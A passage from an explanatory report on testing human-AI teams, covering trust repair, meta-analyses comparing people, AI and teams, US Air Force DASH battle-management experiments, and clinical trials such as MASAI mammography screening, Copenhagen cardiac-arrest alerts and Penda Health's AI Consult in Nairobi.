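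**Repairing trust after an error.** People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than they do. In a simulated evacuation, Robinette and colleagues found that a robot's apology or promise restored trust if it came when people next had to decide whether to follow the robot, but not if it came right after the mistake. If nobody has fixed the fault, however, an effective apology leads to over-reliance. A better message would be: "I misread room 2.14 because of smoke. Treat my results from smoky rooms as unconfirmed." The drawback is that Ben has one more thing to read.

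Under-reliance often has a simpler cause, too many false alarms, and the remedy is to improve the agent or its alert threshold. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. The adjustments may make a good forecast a little worse, but that is better than nobody using it.

### What the Air Force is asking for

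American airmen hear two different messages about AI. At an Air Force conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said the challenge was "building that trust", so that operators with only seconds to act will "push that button". *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that he wants people to begin in the loop and eventually move outside it. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, had put it more bluntly in July: "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). But in May Vice President JD Vance had warned Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*).

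A survey at Luke Air Force Base that drew more than 170 responses found a more basic problem. Many respondents were unsure how to use AI effectively and within the rules, according to EIN Presswire's *Luke Air Force Base shaping how the Air Force integrates artificial intelligence*. The base's AI team warned that such people may avoid AI or turn to unapproved tools. The Air Force is preparing training to give everyone basic AI literacy, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will also require new doctrine and permissions.

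Hiatt's company sells the weapons he wants operators to trust, but he has a point, because an operator who wrongly doubts a working weapon may let a drone through or waste a scarce interceptor on it. However, more trust affects different people differently. If Dina and Karl both followed their agent every time, each would judge 80 patients correctly. Karl's score would rise from 72 and Dina's would fall from 84, and neither would catch any of the agent's mistakes.

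The request is also too general, because an operator may have good reason to trust a weapon to bring down a drone but much less reason to trust the software to tell an enemy drone from a friendly one. The Air Force could instead set two pass marks for each function and test both in simulation. For example, operators might have to act on 95 per cent of correct warnings within five seconds and reject 90 per cent of false ones. If no operator can meet the second mark in five seconds, a campaign to build trust won't help, and the designer has to give operators more time or limit what the weapon may fire at.

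## Testing the team against people alone and the AI alone

An operator can pass both trust tests and still make worse decisions with an agent than the agent would make alone. To detect this, an evaluator needs three arms, or groups, that do the same task: people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than people alone. *Synergy* means that it does better than both people alone and the AI alone.

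Suppose people alone assess 80 of 100 patients correctly, the AI alone 85, and the team 83. A hospital that only compares its staff with and without the AI will see three more correct assessments and probably buy it. Unless the hospital also tests the AI alone, it won't learn that the AI gets two more right than the team.

The difference comes from the cases in which only one side is right:

| First answers | Cases | Team's correct answers |
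|---|---|---|
| **People and AI both right** | 70 | 70 |
| **Only the AI right** | 15 | 10 |
| **Only the people right** | 10 | 3 |
| **Both wrong** | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 83 |

Compared with the AI alone, the people corrected three cases that the AI had wrong but introduced errors in five that it had right. In this simple scheme, a team achieves synergy only when it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. If the people had always known whether to trust their own judgement or the AI's, the team would have reached 95. If they had been right only where the AI was also right, they could not have corrected any of its errors.

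### Most teams fall short of synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams showed augmentation, scoring 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) above people alone. They did not show synergy, as they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of people or the AI did better alone (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

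Whether a team gained or lost depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Teams also did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27) on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. They did better when creating something, such as a text or an image, although the gain of 0.19 could be due to chance.

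In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

Teams may do worse than the AI alone partly because the AI is more often the one that is right when the two disagree. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice at about the same rate. But only the system was right in 171 decisions, and only the physician in 48. The physicians kept 31 of their 48 correct answers but failed to adopt 61 of the system's 171. Their final accuracy was 82.6 per cent, while the published figures imply that the system alone was right about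 87.5 per cent of the time. When the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, they can match its accuracy only if they reject its wrong advice at a much higher rate than its correct advice.

The meta-analysis has limits that matter for team designers. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI beforehand. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion. The method also excludes tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, so it leaves out many of the interdependent teams in command and rescue work. Using the better of two measured scores also sets the standard slightly too high, because the higher score may be partly due to chance.

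Most of those systems were also older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, an update limited to generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, the people alone or the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

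AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so individual figures may contain errors. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Peer-reviewed experiments lag behind the technology, so the results probably describe models weaker than today's.

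Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, so the other 88 per cent could not have detected whether people made the AI's results worse.

Teams did better, relative both to people alone and to whichever of people or AI performed better alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing the work deliberately, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test. AI explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

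*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a more optimistic reading of the 2024 data. For the paper, six researchers went back through the 74 original papers and recorded whether participants learned how their decisions had turned out. They concluded that combining this feedback with explanations was a promising way to increase synergy. The idea is plausible, since people can't learn when to overrule an agent without finding out when it was wrong. It would help a hospital ward more than a battle staff, which gets much less feedback.

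### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-publicised command experiments are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Developers have about two weeks to build tools for part of a battle manager's job, which is to direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Military crews then try the tools in Las Vegas on simulated problems. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, joined several of these tools together.

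| Event | Task | Participants | Reported with AI | Reported for people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DASH-1**, first half of 2025 | One step of battle management | US and Canadian crews, company and military developers | Decisions seven times faster, with no more mistakes | No separate figures |
| **DASH-2**, by September 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Military crews, six companies, one military software team | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
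| **DASH-3**, September 2025 | Build courses of action | US, Canadian and British crews, six companies, one military software team | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans viable | About 19 minutes, with 48% viable |
| **MASH**, May 2026 | Identify possible actions, match weapons, build courses of action | Air Force and Space Force crews, six companies, one military software team | Five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to one captain | 50 to 60 minutes per task |
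| **A further DASH**, 2026 | Battle management with several companies' tools | Air Force battle managers in a crew led by a Space Force officer | No scores | No scores |

The AI in DASH-2 planned quickly but made mistakes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who said that not all the plans were viable and that the errors were subtle. For example, a tool might propose infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. An officer has to know how the weapon works and check the forecast to catch that error.

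The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and describes the software as about as accurate as people. One algorithm gave valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid, and no crew could check all 300 before the target moved.

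In DASH-3, the best AI tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. This compares the best of several tools with the typical performance of people, and the top score is likely to be partly luck. If seven tools were all truly 90 per cent reliable and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top one would score about 97 per cent on average. Luck of this kind can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to ask how the middle tool did.

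The problems were also unusually hard for the human crews. The organisers deliberately gave crews trained mainly in air operations unfamiliar problems involving ships and electronic warfare, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of background and work with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, volunteered many of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

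The winning tool, however, had help from its developers, who had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. A headquarters would have to repeat that preparation whenever the data changed, so the crews' 19 minutes and the tools' time of under a minute do not cover the same amount of work.

The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. This limitation matters because the tools had trouble with weather in DASH-2. In the Air Force's scheme, building a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

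All the figures come from the organiser, which has not named the companies behind the scores. No full dataset appears to be public, so outsiders can't check how many plans were scored or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

The largest gap in the published results is the performance of the combined team. Henley writes that the final demonstrations of DASH-2 compared crews with and without machines, but her accuracy figures are for the software. In DASH-3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the tools' output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Nobody has published how good the plans were after people like her had worked on them. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". The published figures can't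 support this prediction of synergy.

MASH came closer to real work because it chained three functions, with software from different companies passing results from one function to the next. Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time, and no later step catches a mistake, only 73 per cent of the final plans will be sound.

In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task the week before and could now do five or six. His crew had also had a week's practice with the problems, which would have made them faster anyway. Henley mentions better courses of action in the second week but gives no accuracy figures. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and early trends showed faster decisions.

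In the DASH that followed, the laboratory measured baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This is the right comparison for measuring augmentation. The organisers could also test the AI alone, with little extra work, by having the same judges score the tools' unedited plans. They want future problems to be ambiguous, with no perfect answer, which is more realistic but will make blind judging even more important.

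### Diagnostic trials

Medical researchers have published much better data on the same question. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. Access to the model made no significant difference to their scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the medians as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of two points (95 per cent interval −4 to 8).

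GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same written cases. According to the review, the trial compared this score only with that of the physicians without the model, and found GPT-4 ahead by 16 points, with a wide interval of 2 to 30. The physicians with the model scored only slightly higher than those without it, perhaps because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

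Some of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for clinicians and AI to work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the clinician's, point out disagreements and criticise both. One group of clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, while the other had to record an answer before seeing it.

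| Arm | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Clinicians with conventional resources** | 75% |
| **Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion** | 82% |
| **Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first** | 85% |
| **AI alone** | 87% |

The 75 per cent baseline came from the first answers of the clinicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement could come from looking at a case twice. The score for the AI alone is based on 30 responses, and the paper's summary gives it as 90 per cent instead of 87. The AI's lead over the teams was not statistically significant, but a sample that small can't show that the two performed equally well.

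The order made no significant difference to the overall score, although the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points or more. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Everett and colleagues found a likely reason in a sample of 58 cases. When clinicians had entered their answers first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The model had probably anchored on the clinician's opinion, despite instructions to ignore it. A designer can avoid this by having the AI finish its answer without seeing the clinician's, then hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has submitted their own.

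The AI helped mainly by preventing very poor answers. When clinicians answered before seeing the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they saw it, but fell in 8 per cent. Everett and colleagues argue that a safety assessment should consider how severe these drops are as well as how often they occur.

Results also depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered treatment questions that had no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *AI Consilium* adds that the physicians with GPT-4 took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

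### Evidence with newer models

Newer systems have widened the gap on written cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared several current systems with physicians on about 150 primary-care cases. For choosing diagnostic tests, the best general model, a version of Claude Opus, scored 90.3 out of 100, while GPT scored 80.5, Gemini 72.1 and the physicians 66.9. The physicians also came last on initial treatment, with 61.2. The study tested physicians and AI separately, so it does not show how physicians would perform when using AI.

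Some comparisons also put the people at a disadvantage. Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases. Those physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access, so they were no fairer a baseline than an air crew planning a naval rescue. A hospital considering replacing a clinician's decision with an AI's needs to know how well the clinician does with their usual resources.

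The 2026 meta-analysis, in which human-AI teams still fell short, is therefore the closest thing to a current replication of the whole comparison. Researchers badly need a trial in which well-equipped clinicians alone, today's best models alone, and the two together all work on the same cases.

### What a good test includes

The people-alone arm should be the team as it works now, with its usual screens, colleagues and reference books. The AI-alone arm should receive the data the agent would receive in service, and any staff time spent cleaning that data counts towards that arm's workload. All three arms should work on equally difficult cases, and the judges should not know which arm produced each answer.

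Detecting a small difference between arms requires a large sample. An evaluator would need about 5,300 cases per arm to tell 85 per cent from 83 per cent reliably if each arm saw different cases. Using the same cases in every arm reduces the number, as long as no participant remembers a case from an earlier arm.

The test set needs a quota for rare and hard cases. A random sample of 500 patients will include only about five with a condition that affects one in a hundred, too few to show whether the agent recognises it. The evaluator can add more of these cases, report their results separately, and weight them by their real frequency in the overall score.

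The test should also include planted failures of the agent, such as a lost connection or an out-of-date map. The AI-alone arm has to go through the same failures without a person to notice them. In command exercises, a group of officers should play an enemy who tries to deceive the agent.

Fatigue can reverse a result too. A volunteer who does six cases on a quiet afternoon may correct more of the agent's mistakes than the same person would at 5 a.m. Since the agent doesn't get tired, a test with only fresh people will overstate the team's advantage over the agent alone, or understate its shortfall. Running part of the test at the end of real shifts would show by how much.

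Finally, the score should weight each error by the harm it causes. The invented figures below extend the earlier example to 1,000 patients and count each missed emergency as 20 ordinary errors.

| | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All errors** | 200 | 150 | 170 |
| **Missed emergencies among them** | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| **Harm score** | 428 | 720 | 360 |

The AI has the fewest errors but the worst harm score, because many of its errors are missed emergencies. Here the team is safer than the AI whenever a missed emergency is given more than twice the weight of another error. Clinicians and patients should agree on the weights before anyone sees the results, or someone will be tempted to pick weights that favour the system they want to buy.

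### Whether a person should stay in the decision

If the AI alone still does better after such a test, keeping a person in the decision leads to avoidable deaths or injuries. In the original example it causes 20 extra errors per 1,000 patients, and the patients harmed by those errors gain nothing from a person having the final say. In air defence, waiting for approval may also let the missile through. If the person is really there to take the blame, as Green fears, removing the approval step is at least more honest.

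The first argument for keeping a person on the team is that most of the AI's wins come from written cases in which somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to record. *Beyond autonomy*, a perspective article in a radiology journal, notes that AMIE, a Google system that beat primary-care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria, worked only in text, with unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for what happened next. Trials with real patients and callers are a better guide to what would happen in a clinic.

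People and AI also make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining several people with several AI models were the most accurate on written cases, because one side often got right what the other got wrong. This is a good argument for combining independent opinions, but a weaker one for giving a single doctor a veto, which is what most of the disappointing experiments tested.

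A high average score also doesn't rule out a failure that affects every case at once. A faulty update to a shared agent could harm patients on the same day in every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. An adversary who finds a weakness in a targeting agent can exploit it repeatedly. A person can help prevent such harm even if they lower the score on ordinary days, but only if they would notice the fault and could stop the agent in time.

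Whether to let the AI decide alone can usually be settled separately for each type of case, though both sides tend to treat it as one decision about the whole job. A hospital could let the AI decide alone on a type of case where repeated tests show that staff change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, taking into account harm and the agent's failures. Clinicians would keep the cases where they improve the results, and the time saved would let them examine those patients properly. Someone would still be accountable for the arrangement and have the power to suspend it. If the law requires a person to approve the AI's decisions, the hospital should redesign how people and AI work together until approval no longer makes the results worse.

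The published DASH results don't justify taking people out of targeting decisions, because they don't show how often crews improved or damaged the machines' plans. A viability score also measures only whether a plan would work. A tool can score 97 per cent without assessing whether the target is worth the danger to people nearby, which is a moral and legal judgement.

A hospital that lets an AI make some decisions alone should still send a random share of those cases to clinicians who cannot see the AI's answer. Without their answers for comparison, the hospital could not tell whether an update had made the AI worse than the staff it replaced.

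## Trying the team in live service

A team that does well in a test still has to work with a hospital's own cameras, network and staff. Google's software for diabetic eye disease had done well in tests, and Thailand needed help with screening. According to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, the country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of the patients each year.

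*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used deep learning software to grade pictures of patients' eyes. The nurses had been sending the pictures to an ophthalmologist, who could take weeks to reply. The software returned a result within minutes, but only if the picture was good enough. Most clinics had no room that the nurses could darken to widen the patient's pupils, and the software did not grade 21 per cent of the 1,838 pictures from the first six months because of their quality. The clinic then had to refer the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, because the journey to a distant hospital might be unnecessary.

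*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later report from the Thai screening programme, gives the software an accuracy of 94.7 per cent for disease that threatens sight, but that figure does not measure how the software affected the clinics' work. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 31.5 per cent of the 7,651 patients, some because of an ungradable image or poor eyesight. The National Academies committee was therefore too harsh in calling the system unusable in Thailand, but the clinics did have to work around it.

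### From silent running to a randomised trial

A hospital can look for such problems in stages, giving the agent more influence over real patients at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent running** | The agent works on live cases and the hospital records its output, but staff do not see it. | Unreadable images, missing data, delays, breakdowns, and how many alerts would be right | What people would do with the output |
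| **Limited pilot** | A few staff use the agent on real cases while somebody watches closely. | Confusing screens, alerts that come too late, and work that nobody planned for | Whether results improve, because there are few cases and the volunteers are often keen |
| **Randomised trial** | Chance decides which patients, calls or staff get the agent. | Whether the team does better with the agent than without it | Very rare harms, and whether the effect lasts |

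Silent running would have revealed the ungradable images in Thailand within weeks, but only a pilot could have revealed that nurses were discouraging patients from taking part. The hospital should set the conditions for moving to the next stage in advance, such as a maximum share of ungradable images and a maximum number of alerts per shift. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on the project will probably find a reason to continue.

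### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave every scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how high-risk scans went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal proportions to this arrangement or to the usual two readers, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

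The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the detection and workload figures from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
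| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% | Significantly higher with AI |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference |
| **Reading workload** | | | 44.2% lower with AI |

The fall in workload implies that nearly nine in ten scans in the AI group had only one reader. A single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught, so the primary outcome was *interval cancers*, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

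MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new arrangement was not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The margin was 20 per cent, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so the AI arrangement passed. The AI group had fewer interval cancers, but the data are also compatible with a rate 18 per cent higher, or about 32 more per 100,000 women. To show that AI reduced interval cancers, the trial would have needed an upper end below 1.

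A non-inferiority standard makes sense when the new arrangement has another advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. But the margin is a judgement about how much harm that advantage is worth, and a patient might well choose a smaller margin than a hospital that is short of radiologists. Anything that makes the two groups more alike, such as staff ignoring the agent, also makes the trial easier to pass.

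The gain in sensitivity needs care too, because sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. Finding more cancers raises it even if some of them would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may have been harmless. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are less often dangerous.

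The trial compared two ways of dividing the work, so it cannot show whether the risk scores or the marks on the scans led to the detection of the extra cancers. Dividing the work differently may give different results. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection was only 4 per cent higher, enough to establish non-inferiority.

### Listening for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

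The model in Copenhagen's emergency call centre could only advise, unlike the MASAI software, which determined how many people read a scan. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. It analysed the audio of each call and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability exceeded a set threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher, who was a nurse or paramedic, could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can also tell the caller how to start chest compressions.

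Over 16 months the model processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests that had begun before an ambulance crew arrived. It detected 85.0 per cent of these arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. In an earlier study of recorded calls it had detected 84.1 per cent, so it worked as well in service as it had in testing. However, the servers were too small, and a quarter of all calls went unprocessed.

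Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the alert was correct.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed arrests** | 318 | 336 |
| **Dispatcher recognised the arrest** | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| **Average time to recognition** | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
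| **Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions** | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The counts give an interval of roughly −2 to 7 percentage points for the improvement in recognition, so the alert may still have helped a little.

The alert could not have helped much, because the dispatchers and the model mostly recognised the same cardiac arrests. Even with the alert hidden, dispatchers recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the model detected, which left at most 9.5 percentage points to gain. Blomberg and colleagues had based their sample size on a difference of ten points, which dispatchers could not have reached even by following every alert.

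The alerts also gave dispatchers little reason to change their minds. More than four in five were false, a problem sepsis warnings share, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its alerts. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a correct alert when they could see it, and 22 seconds after when it was hidden. In 22 calls, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest despite the alert. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training.

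Obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests, but it would also have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest. A city with enough crews might accept this, since it is an increase of only 2.7 per cent. Fewer ambulances would be needed if dispatchers responded to an alert by asking again whether the patient was breathing normally, and sent the extra vehicles only if the answer was worrying.

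### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes clinicians type during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced it.

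The first version, in February 2024, gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The second version ran automatically each time a clinician finished a section of the notes. It interrupted only for a likely serious error, showing a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge but could overrule. For lesser concerns it showed a yellow bell, which clinicians could ignore.

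If the tool found nothing wrong, it showed a green tick. Penda added the tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting in case an alert was coming. It also moved the checks earlier in the visit, because clinicians were reluctant to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. In the first month, the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, and Penda had to rework the software. Clinicians who saw the red alerts that month also left the problems unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see them.

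Penda then began an active rollout. Experienced users coached their colleagues, and managers told each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40 per cent in the silent group. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had involved the tool, looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits.

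| Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | First month | Active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking the history** | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| **Ordering tests** | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| **Diagnosis** | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| **Treatment** | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The published figures imply that, during the active rollout, about 49 per cent of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57 per cent of those without it. For diagnostic errors, the figures were about 29 and 35 per cent.

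Only clinicians with the tool received the coaching, so the study cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of the alerts. The physicians judged visits from written notes, which were longer in the AI group, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group did not feel better, but the difference was not significant.

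OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. This was a good reason to want an independent trial, though it does not make the results wrong.

The study also shows that running a tool silently can raise a moral problem. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the silent group, and the tool had recorded several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant in the other group died during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Before running an agent silently, a hospital should decide who will read the hidden output, how soon, and which findings justify telling the clinician.

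### The later trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

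The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (95 per cent interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 per cent of the AI group but only 9 per cent of the control group. Neither result shows that the tool reduced treatment failure, and a large benefit is unlikely.

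Reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly. A panel of Kenyan family physicians also examined 1,000 cases with red alerts. It judged 92 per cent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought that only 28 per cent of these decisions were justified, so clinicians may have rejected a lot of good advice.

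This trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide to what an ordinary buyer could expect than the study with the active rollout. It began in the same network four days after that study ended, and some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool's alerts. That would make the tool's benefit look smaller.

Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who credits the tool with catching a child's illness: "That child would have just gone home." A few such cases could easily be real but too rare to change the average for 9,347 patients.

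### Choosing the outcome, the unit and the stopping rule

Errors in notes are common, so a trial can detect a change in them fairly quickly. Patients care more about what happens to them afterwards, but those outcomes are often rare, which makes changes in them harder to detect. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, which is a large effect to expect from pop-up messages. Under similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent would take roughly 220,000 patients.

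The designer should first work out how many bad outcomes the agent could prevent if everybody used it perfectly. Running the agent silently can provide this number. In Copenhagen, a silent run would have shown before the trial that a ten-point gain was impossible. The trial should also measure the problems the agent causes. The Copenhagen trial's primary outcome left out the 4,283 false alerts.

Chance assigned individual women in MASAI, calls in Copenhagen and clinicians in Nairobi. Assigning calls is efficient, but the same dispatcher handles both kinds and may carry over what the alerts have taught them. Assigning clinicians reduces this problem, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information:

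design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation between patients of the same clinician

effective sample = patients ÷ design effect

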